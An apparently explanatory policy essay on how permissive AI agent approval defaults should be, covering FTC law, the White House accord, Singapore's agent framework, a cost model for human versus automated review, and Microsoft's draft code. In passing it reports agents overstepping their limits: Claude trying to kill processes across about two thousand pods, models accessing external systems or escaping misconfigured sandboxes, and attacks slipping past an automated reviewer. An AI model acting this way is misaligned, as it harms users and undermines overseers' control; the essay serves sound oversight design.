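The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer protection agency, can act against deceptive or unfair practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably about something that matters to their decisions. Claims about safeguards can meet this definition.

The law on deception governs how a vendor describes a default more than how permissive the default is. For example, if a vendor advertises an agent that "always asks before spending money" and the agent buys add-ons without asking, the FTC could treat the claim as deceptive, because it is specific and customers would rely on it when they connected a card. If the vendor had clearly disclosed that the agent buys add-ons of up to $50 without asking, the claim would be true, even though the default would be just as permissive.

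It can be harder to judge whether a real label misleads people. Michael and Roesner found that the Claude chatbot created an email draft without asking, even though they had set the tool to "Needs approval". The answer would depend on what a reasonable user expects such a label to cover, and an unsent draft might not matter enough for the label to count as misleading.

A truthfully described default could still be unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh. Claude Code users would struggle to argue that auto mode is unfair, because they get a notice and can return to Manual with one key combination. The argument is stronger where the risk is hidden and users have no setting to change, as with the single database that Replit once gave each app. The FTC would still have to show substantial injury, and Lemkin recovered his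 data.

In October 2026, the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations, according to CBS News's *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. The agency had begun the inquiry that summer and reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said people at other AI companies had received similar demands, according to Axios's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*. Anthropic said the inquiry could bring significant costs and change how it designs its models. A subpoena demands information and doesn't establish that a company broke the law. The documents on safeguards might cover oversight defaults, but those defaults aren't among the reported topics.

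On 3 December, the Justice Department announced guidance for prosecutors who assess compliance programmes at companies that develop, deploy or use AI. Officials highlighted controls on agents, monitoring and independent testing, according to EconoTimes' *Justice Department Sets Corporate Compliance Guidance for Super Intelligence* (2026). Prosecutors consider a company's compliance programme when they decide whether to charge it, so a company that lets every employee use bypass mode might have to explain why. The guidance doesn't put similar pressure on individual subscribers, who have no compliance programme.

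### The White House accord

President Trump and six AI companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control that companies should establish for their most advanced models:

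- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- a committee of independent board members that receives reports from the others

None of these layers sets an agent's starting permissions or treats consumer and enterprise plans differently. The closest commitment is that companies should ensure their models don't hack or access technical systems in unintended ways. A sandbox or an automated reviewer could help a company meet that commitment, but the accord doesn't require either. The commitment followed incidents in which models accessed external systems during the companies' own tests, which is a different problem from a customer's agent deleting the wrong branch.

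The accord creates no legal duties. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump called it "morally binding" and describes the one-page text as deliberately light-touch. The text refers only vaguely to possible future laws. On 3 December, the companies agreed to form the internal teams and hire auditors by the end of the year, but *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) notes that they face no penalty for missing the deadline.

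The companies also set January dates for control standards and board reviews, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). Those standards could still address product defaults. If a company counted its automated reviewer among its controls, an auditor might measure the reviewer's miss rate and provide some of the independent confirmation Willison asked for. But a company could also apply the accord only to its models and leave its products' permission modes out of the audit.

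### Singapore's advice on approval

In January 2026, Singapore launched a voluntary framework for organisations that deploy AI agents. Conventus Law, a legal publisher, calls it the first in the world designed specifically for agents. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency, published the current version, *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026).

IMDA distinguishes between what an agent can access and how freely it can decide what to do. It describes four levels of human involvement, from a person approving every action to a person only observing, and doesn't recommend one level for all agents. It advises organisations to require approval at significant checkpoints, such as when an agent is about to edit sensitive data, permanently delete data, send communications or make payments, or when it behaves unusually, for example by opening a database outside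 its normal work.

This advice is stricter than some current defaults. According to Anthropic's August guide, Claude in Chrome could send messages without approval from websites the user had chosen to always allow. But requiring approval for every message in an email assistant would soon cause approval fatigue. An organisation might follow the spirit of the advice by requiring approval for messages to new recipients or large mailing lists and letting the assistant send routine replies without it.

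IMDA also wants approval requests to be short, clear about the risk and free of long logs. The experiment by Hossain and colleagues supports being clear about the risk, but a log of earlier steps also helped the volunteers. A vendor that shortens a prompt by removing the history of the action can therefore make it less useful.

To detect rubber-stamping, IMDA suggests tracking how often people reject or change an agent's actions and how long they take. Both measures can mislead. A low rejection rate may mean only that the agent rarely proposes anything bad, and in Yan's study the group that spent slightly longer on each prompt let more overreach through. An organisation could learn more by occasionally planting a harmless imitation of a dangerous request, as the research vendor did in Anthropic's tester study.

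IMDA prefers fixed technical limits to instructions in a prompt. It recommends giving agents only the access their task needs and preventing users from giving an agent more authority than they have themselves. The December failure at Amazon illustrates why an organisation needs both rules, since the Kiro agent reportedly had no more authority than the engineer but far more than the repair required.

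IMDA advises blocking an action when the approval system fails. Codex's Auto-review does this, but Codex can still run without an administrator's centrally stored requirements if it fails to download them.

Organisations remain accountable for the agents they deploy. IMDA suggests that leaders decide the permitted uses and the limits on data access, product teams design and test the agent, security teams set baseline protections, and users follow the rules and report problems. Contracts should state the vendor's responsibilities. If a vendor's controls fall short, the organisation should find another product or restrict what the agent can reach. MSD, a drug company with 75,000 employees, restricts agents built into other companies' software by confining them to that software by default.

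IMDA presents the approval defaults of CodeBuddy, a coding agent from the Chinese technology company Tencent, as a case study in the framework and doesn't tell other vendors to copy them. By default, CodeBuddy can read files without asking but needs approval for edits, shell commands and web requests. Approval for edits lasts for one session, while approval for a shell command can be permanent for that command or project, even though a shell command can do more damage than an edit. To reduce the danger, CodeBuddy asks again if a later command looks suspicious, and it explains complex commands in plain language. Users and organisations can change the defaults for each project according to its risk.

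The US standards agency NIST gives more general advice in its *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023), which is voluntary and predates most current agents. NIST recommends that organisations define roles for human oversight and assess and document how that oversight works, but it does not specify a level of approval.

Singapore's advice is harder to apply to home subscribers. According to Conventus Law's summary, people who only interact with an agent should learn about its limits and have a human to contact, while those who work with one should receive training. An employer can arrange this for its staff, but a home subscriber depends on the vendor. IMDA also suggests letting users set their own limits, such as requiring approval for purchases above a certain amount. That would suit home subscribers well, but it protects only those who know about the setting and use it.

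## Should defaults differ by plan, and who should set them?

Since no law limits how much an agent may do without approval, vendors choose the default. For about six weeks in 2026, Anthropic started Enterprise customers in a different mode from individuals and small teams.

### Reasons for treating plans differently

Six reasons could support such a difference. Anthropic has stated some of them, and the others are inferences.

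| Reason | Stated or inferred | What it could justify |
|---|---|---|
| Administrators need time to review a change | Stated by Anthropic | A later date for organisations |
| Cloud partners have to make the change too | Stated by Anthropic, in passing | A later date on their platforms |
| Contracts and compliance | Inferred | Prompts or logs where a particular obligation requires them |
| Agents can reach shared production systems | Inferred | Tighter limits on access |
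| Users differ in expertise | Stated about users, inferred about plans | Different settings for different jobs |
| Interruptions are inconvenient | Stated by Anthropic, for every plan | No difference between plans |

Administrators need time because the automated reviewer has no information about their systems. They may have to describe the company's repositories to it, write deny rules and try the mode on ordinary work. This justifies a later date for their plans, but not a permanent difference between plans, and Anthropic ended the difference in late September.

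Coordination with partners explains less of the delay. Anthropic said it was working with the cloud companies to change the default on their platforms and stop charging for the reviewer's checks there. That doesn't explain why customers on Claude Enterprise, Anthropic's own plan, also waited.

Contracts and compliance are a better reason for defaults to differ by plan, although Anthropic's announcement doesn't mention them. Resilient Cyber points out that a company using agents built into another firm's software inherits that firm's security decisions but stays accountable for its own data. If the company has promised its clients that an employee approves every change to their records, a new default could immediately put it in breach. But a freelancer on an individual plan can sign the same contract. Anthropic's HIPAA configuration, in which sessions still start in Manual, handles this better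 because the default depends on the customer's obligations rather than the size of the plan.

Anthropic has made auto mode the default for all use of Claude Code in its own offices, despite the argument that shared production systems call for more human approval. The argument is that an agent at a large company can do more damage, so a person should approve more of its actions. Anthropic reports that in one long internal session, Claude tried to kill processes across roughly two thousand pods (groups of containers that run together) and had queued deletions that would have shut down training jobs running on hundreds of GPUs. The automated reviewer flagged the commands before they ran. This is one success that Anthropic chose to publish, and its staff know the reviewer's weaknesses better than any customer does. Still, Anthropic had a great deal to lose and decided that automated review was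 compatible with high stakes.

Expertise varies as much within plans as between them, since an Enterprise plan covers both non-technical office workers and the engineers who run the servers.

Convenience would have been a reason to move Enterprise first. Employers pay for the time their staff lose to interruptions, and Anthropic promotes auto mode to organisations by citing how much more code its users ship.

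### Individuals have less to fall back on

There is also a case for giving individuals the stricter default, because they have no administrator to lock bypass mode, usually no exported log to show what went wrong, and no legal department to try to recover losses. Anthropic moved these customers, who have the fewest other protections, to a new default first, while Enterprise customers could wait and see how it went.

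In *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, written in 2023 when agents could do much less, Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues at OpenAI consider an agent that makes medical diagnoses. More of the responsibility may fall on the user if that user is a doctor in a hospital, and more on the company if it markets the agent as a personal diagnostic app. They offer this as an illustration, not a rule for dividing responsibility. By the same reasoning, though, a vendor owes more care to individual subscribers when it picks a default, because nobody else will check the choice for them.

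Defaults can be more careful without adding prompts. Extra prompts do little for someone who approves commands without understanding them. The protections that best replace an administrator work without anyone's attention, such as a sandbox, a live database the agent can't write to, or a backup the vendor makes automatically.

Shavit and colleagues also suggest giving users a ledger of the agent's actions, which slows the agent less than requiring approval does. They add that actions people can review only afterwards should be easier to reverse than those that need approval. This would make a good rule for consumer defaults. An assistant could archive newsletters and list them for the user in the evening, but it would have to ask before replying to the user's landlord.

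### What a setting costs

A simple model helps to test the argument about production systems. The expected cost of a setting is

*N*(*pmL* + *qc*)

where *N* is the number of actions the agent attempts, *p* the share that are dangerous, *m* the miss rate of whoever reviews them, *L* the average loss from a miss, *q* the share of actions that interrupt a person, and *c* the cost of one interruption. So *pmL* is the damage that gets through, per action, and *qc* is the cost of people's attention.

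Suppose an agent attempts 10,000 actions, ten of them dangerous. Manual approval interrupts someone for 30% of actions, automated review does so for 1%, and each interruption costs 25 cents. These numbers are invented. The first pair of miss rates in the table comes from Anthropic's tester study. In the second pair, 17% is the share of real overreach that Anthropic's automated reviewer missed in March, and 5% is an invented rate for an expert who reads every command.

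| Miss rates (person, automated reviewer) | Loss per miss | Cost of manual approval | Cost of automated review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 86% and 11% | $100 | $1,610 | $135 |
| 86% and 11% | $10,000 | $86,750 | $11,025 |
| 5% and 17% | $100 | $800 | $195 |
| 5% and 17% | $10,000 | $5,750 | $17,025 |

At the testers' miss rates, the extra cost of manual approval rises from $1,475 to $75,725 if each missed dangerous command costs a hundred times as much. This is because a person misses more of those commands than the reviewer does.

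The algebra is short. Write *m*ₕ and *q*ₕ for the person and *m*ₐ and *q*ₐ for the automated reviewer. Manual approval then costs more by

*N*[*pL*(*m*ₕ − *m*ₐ) + *c*(*q*ₕ − *q*ₐ)]

Manual approval interrupts people more often, so the second part is positive. If people also miss more than the reviewer does, the first part is positive too, and manual approval costs more at every value of *L*. High stakes therefore favour manual approval only where people miss less than the reviewer does. There, it becomes cheaper once *L* exceeds *c*(*q*ₕ − *q*ₐ) / *p*(*m*ₐ − *m*ₕ), which is about $604 with the second pair of miss rates.

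A company that wants manual approval for its production systems therefore needs some evidence that its engineers would outperform the reviewer. A miss rate of 5% is optimistic, because even the best-informed volunteers in the experiment by Hossain and colleagues let through about a quarter of the harmful requests. The company could test its engineers with planted harmful commands.

It could also ask for approval only where missing a dangerous action would be expensive. Suppose 100 of the 10,000 actions touch production and include five of the ten dangerous ones. A miss costs $10,000 in production and $100 elsewhere. With the second pair of miss rates, automated review of everything costs about $8,610, and manual approval of everything costs about $3,275. Manual approval for production actions and automated review for the rest costs about $2,635. An engineer who gets 100 prompts is more likely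 to keep reading them than one who gets 3,000. This saving comes from sorting actions by consequence, which neither a plan-wide Manual default nor a plan-wide auto mode does.

The model gives one loss of $1 million the same weight as ten thousand losses of $100, although the single loss could bankrupt a small firm and the smaller ones would be spread over years. A firm at risk of bankruptcy has reason to pay extra for safety, but it would do better to reduce *L* by restricting what the agent can access than to rely on a tired reviewer. The model also omits the setting's effect on the number of actions. An agent that rarely has to wait will attempt more, and some of the extra actions will be useful work whose value the model doesn't include.

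### Who should choose the starting value

Shavit and colleagues imagine a user outside Japan who asks an AI assistant to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake. The assistant buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan, and the user notices too late to get a refund. The developer could have built a more reliable model, the company that runs the assistant could have required approval, the user could have refused to let it buy anything, and the airline could have insisted on a human's consent. Because each could have prevented the purchase, each can blame the others. Shavit and colleagues want at least one person or organisation to be accountable for every uncompensated direct harm, but they make no strong recommendation about who that should be.

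The cost model gives another reason why the parties disagree. A home user bears the loss from a miss and also puts up with the interruptions. In a company, the employer bears most of the loss, while the developer puts up with the prompts. The vendor bears little of the customer's loss and earns more when people hand more work to its agents.

The vendor nevertheless has the best information. It can compare permission modes across millions of interactions, and when it finds a weakness it can fix the reviewer for everyone. No single customer could have improved the reviewer as well as Anthropic did during Apollo Research's tests. Anthropic received a set of successful attacks and strengthened auto mode against them, mainly by giving the reviewer more context. Apollo then tried other attacks that Anthropic had never had access to, and auto mode caught about half of those it would previously have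 missed.

But Anthropic promotes auto mode partly by saying it lets agents work longer, so the company that judges whether the setting is safe also has a financial interest in the answer. And when customers share the same reviewer, an attack that gets past it for one customer may get past it for all of them, whereas people make different mistakes at different times.

Shavit and colleagues also expected the cost of monitoring to be a problem, because checking every output with a second model could double the computing bill, and competing companies might cut back on checks to lower their prices. Anthropic and OpenAI have since stopped charging most customers for their reviewers. Those customers no longer save money by turning the checks off, but each check is now an expense for the vendor. A vendor could save money by using a smaller, weaker reviewing model, and few customers would be able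 to tell.

An administrator knows things the vendor can't, such as which server is live, which records are subject to a contract and which employees understand the database. Anthropic reports that the Adobe team that looks after pricing and promotional pages in more than 90 countries runs its agents in auto mode, and engineers review the finished changes. This makes sense because Adobe checks the pages before they go out, which a vendor couldn't assume every customer does.

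Individuals have no administrator, and in a five-person firm the job may fall to whoever set up the email accounts. More experienced administrators make mistakes too. Resilient Cyber cites research by the UK's AI Security Institute and others in which advanced models reliably escaped sandboxes with common configuration errors. An administrator may also make settings too strict, because the company will blame them for a deleted database but probably not for the hours their colleagues spend answering approval prompts.

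Users have the best claim to decide a setting that depends on their own preferences. Michael and Roesner give the example of a policy that lets an agent send passport details only to recognised airlines. This is too strict for someone who books through a small specialist agency and too loose for someone who never wants an agent to share a passport number. No single vendor default could suit both.

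Most products give users control through a stream of approval prompts, and people get tired of those. A user's choices can also harm others, such as parents who receive an email about somebody else's child. For some agents, one user's wishes shouldn't determine the permissions. Michael and Roesner mention customer service agents, which must serve many people with conflicting aims. If each user could set the permissions, a malicious customer could act through the agent.

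A regulator earns nothing from longer sessions. It can also require the same minimum of every vendor, so that a careful company doesn't lose customers to a careless one, a competitive pressure that worried Shavit and colleagues. Its main weakness is that it moves slowly. The EU had just postponed its oversight duties for most high-risk systems by sixteen months while Anthropic was changing its default for one group of customers after another.

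A rule can also entrench the wrong practice. If a legislature had required human approval of every command in early 2026, it would have mandated a check that caught fewer than one in seven planted commands in Anthropic's study. Anthropic's researchers had argued that such requirements "will create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits," as Resilient Cyber quotes them. Anthropic has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but the evidence from its testers supports it, at least for shell commands. A consumer assistant that asks a clear question before spending money is a different case.

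A regulator could avoid this problem by requiring vendors to measure and disclose what their defaults do. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) treats autonomy as a design decision that a company can make independently of its model's capability, and proposes measuring the two separately. It also proposes autonomy certificates, which could give buyers a common way to compare products whose settings now have names as different as "Manual" and `on-request`. But a certificate would go out of date quickly. Anthropic, for example, changed what auto mode permits several times in six months without renaming it.

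### A minimum that organisations can tighten

These four parties can share the decision. The vendor could set a minimum level of oversight that nobody can lower, organisations could add stricter limits, and users could choose freely within both. Codex and Claude Code already let administrators tighten the settings, but their minimum is weak, because a user whose organisation has set no limits can choose Full access or bypass mode. Anthropic set a firmer minimum for Claude in Chrome, which needs explicit permission in every mode before it enters sensitive information or gives another app access to an account.

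Microsoft has gone further in specifying whose instructions take priority. On 14 September 2026 it opened a six-week consultation on Microsoft AI's draft *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* for the company's own MAI models. *Microsoft's AI Code Of Conduct Puts You Second* (Hennis, 2026) describes a chain of command that ranks the code first, the policies of "operators" second and users' preferences third. Operators are the people and organisations that build products on the models, and they take responsibility for using them appropriately.

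Several of the draft's requirements would limit how freely an agent can act:

- Autonomous work has an agreed stopping condition, and the model may not continue past it or restart without renewed authorisation.
- A model with access to a computer system should have no more privileges than it needs.
- The model makes lasting operations visible before they run.
- Web pages, files, tool outputs and other AI systems have no authority over the model by default.
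- The model never resists a person who interrupts, corrects or shuts it down, and never hides its actions from human auditors.

If a model can finish a task only by seriously violating the code, it must fail the task. An operator therefore can't instruct it to ignore a shutdown in order to finish an overnight job.

The stopping condition resembles a 2023 suggestion by Shavit and colleagues that agents could "time out" at intervals until a person reviewed and reauthorised them. Periodic review suits long-running agents better than approval of each action, because the person makes one decision about a stretch of work. It could still become a formality if the agent reaches the limit every ten minutes. The requirement to make lasting operations visible is weaker than a requirement for approval, since a product could show someone a deletion without waiting for an answer.

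The draft is far from a product setting. Microsoft wasn't yet using it in training when it opened the consultation, and plans a revised version towards the end of the year to guide model development in 2027 and beyond. The code also applies to the model, not the product around it. Hennis notes that it would cover MAI-Code-1.1-Flash, a Microsoft model built into the coding assistant GitHub Copilot, but not another company's model just because Microsoft hosts it. Two people using the same Microsoft product could therefore have different protections if different models answered them. The draft leaves legal and contractual duties unchanged, and Hennis advises companies to treat it "as evidence, not as a control".

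OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a similar ranking, a chain of command made up of its specification for model behaviour and instructions from OpenAI, developers and users. Both companies' rankings work only if the model follows them. A Codex requirement that excludes Full access holds even if the model misreads its instructions, so important minimums should be set as technical limits as well as written principles.

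A vendor could set the minimum too low for commercial reasons, or so high that it obstructs harmless work. For example, someone testing an agent on an empty virtual machine needs no approval prompts. Based on the cost model, the minimum should probably cover rare actions that could cause large, irreversible losses. Asking before an agent transfers money, wipes a live database or emails a thousand people adds very few interruptions, while asking before every file edit adds many. Shavit and colleagues proposed a milder version for ordinary choices, in which agents start from common-sense assumptions, such as that users would rather not have their money spent, and users can overrule them with a specific request.

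Another option is to have each agent begin by making suggestions and give it more permissions as it proves reliable. In TechRadar's *Why "I approve" can become the most dangerous button in enterprise AI*, Markus Nispel, an executive at the network company Extreme Networks, compares an agent to a junior engineer who doesn't get full access to production on the first day. This approach works well for common errors, which soon show up, but poorly for rare ones. An agent that attempts one dangerous action in every thousand has about a 61% chance of completing its first 500 actions without attempting any. An administrator who then relaxed the settings would know very little about the most important risk.

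### When a vendor changes a default

Changing a default that people already rely on raises further questions about notice, consent and evidence. Anthropic promised Enterprise administrators a warning before it changed their starting mode in Claude Code, but individuals who had missed the announcement got a notice only after the change had reached them. Some individuals would have needed the warning more than the administrators did, such as a freelancer who keeps a client's live passwords in the project folder and counts on seeing every command. Anthropic could have shown individuals the same notice a week earlier with almost no extra effort.

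Consent is a harder issue. Anthropic asked only people who had already set their own default whether they wanted to switch. It could have asked everyone, showing the old and new modes equally prominently with neither preselected. In the model, this adds one interruption per person. Some people would click through the prompt, as they do with others, and a vendor that wants a particular answer can word the question to get it. But asking everyone would at least have separated the developers who liked Manual mode from those who had never noticed it.

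For consent to mean much, people also have to be able to withdraw it. When Michael and Roesner tested Cowork in early summer 2026, they found no way for users to revoke the agent's permission to read or delete files in a folder, except through the operating system, where that was possible, or by uninstalling the app. New sessions started without the permission, but old sessions kept it when reopened. Michael and Roesner also argue that any agent that uses a model to decide on permissions must make clear when and how it does so. Otherwise, users can't tell what they have agreed to.

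Whether a new default helps depends mainly on how often people and the automated reviewer each miss danger in the same kind of work. Anthropic published both miss rates for planted commands in Claude Code. When it announced auto mode for most of its other apps, it did not publish both rates for email, documents or calendars, which people may well review better than shell commands. Before changing the default for a new group of users, a vendor should publish both miss rates for that group's work and how often the reviewer blocks harmless actions. An outside tester should have access to the same cases.

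One round of tests isn't enough because the reviewer keeps changing. In Apollo's second round, the strengthened version of auto mode missed about 2% of the attacks that the earlier version had caught. The change was worthwhile overall, but a company most worried about attacks in that 2% would want to know. Vendors could number each set of rules, publish new test results with it, and let administrators keep the previous set for a few weeks while they test the new one. Administrators who kept the old set would go without the new fixes, so vendors would need a way to push urgent restrictions to everyone at once.
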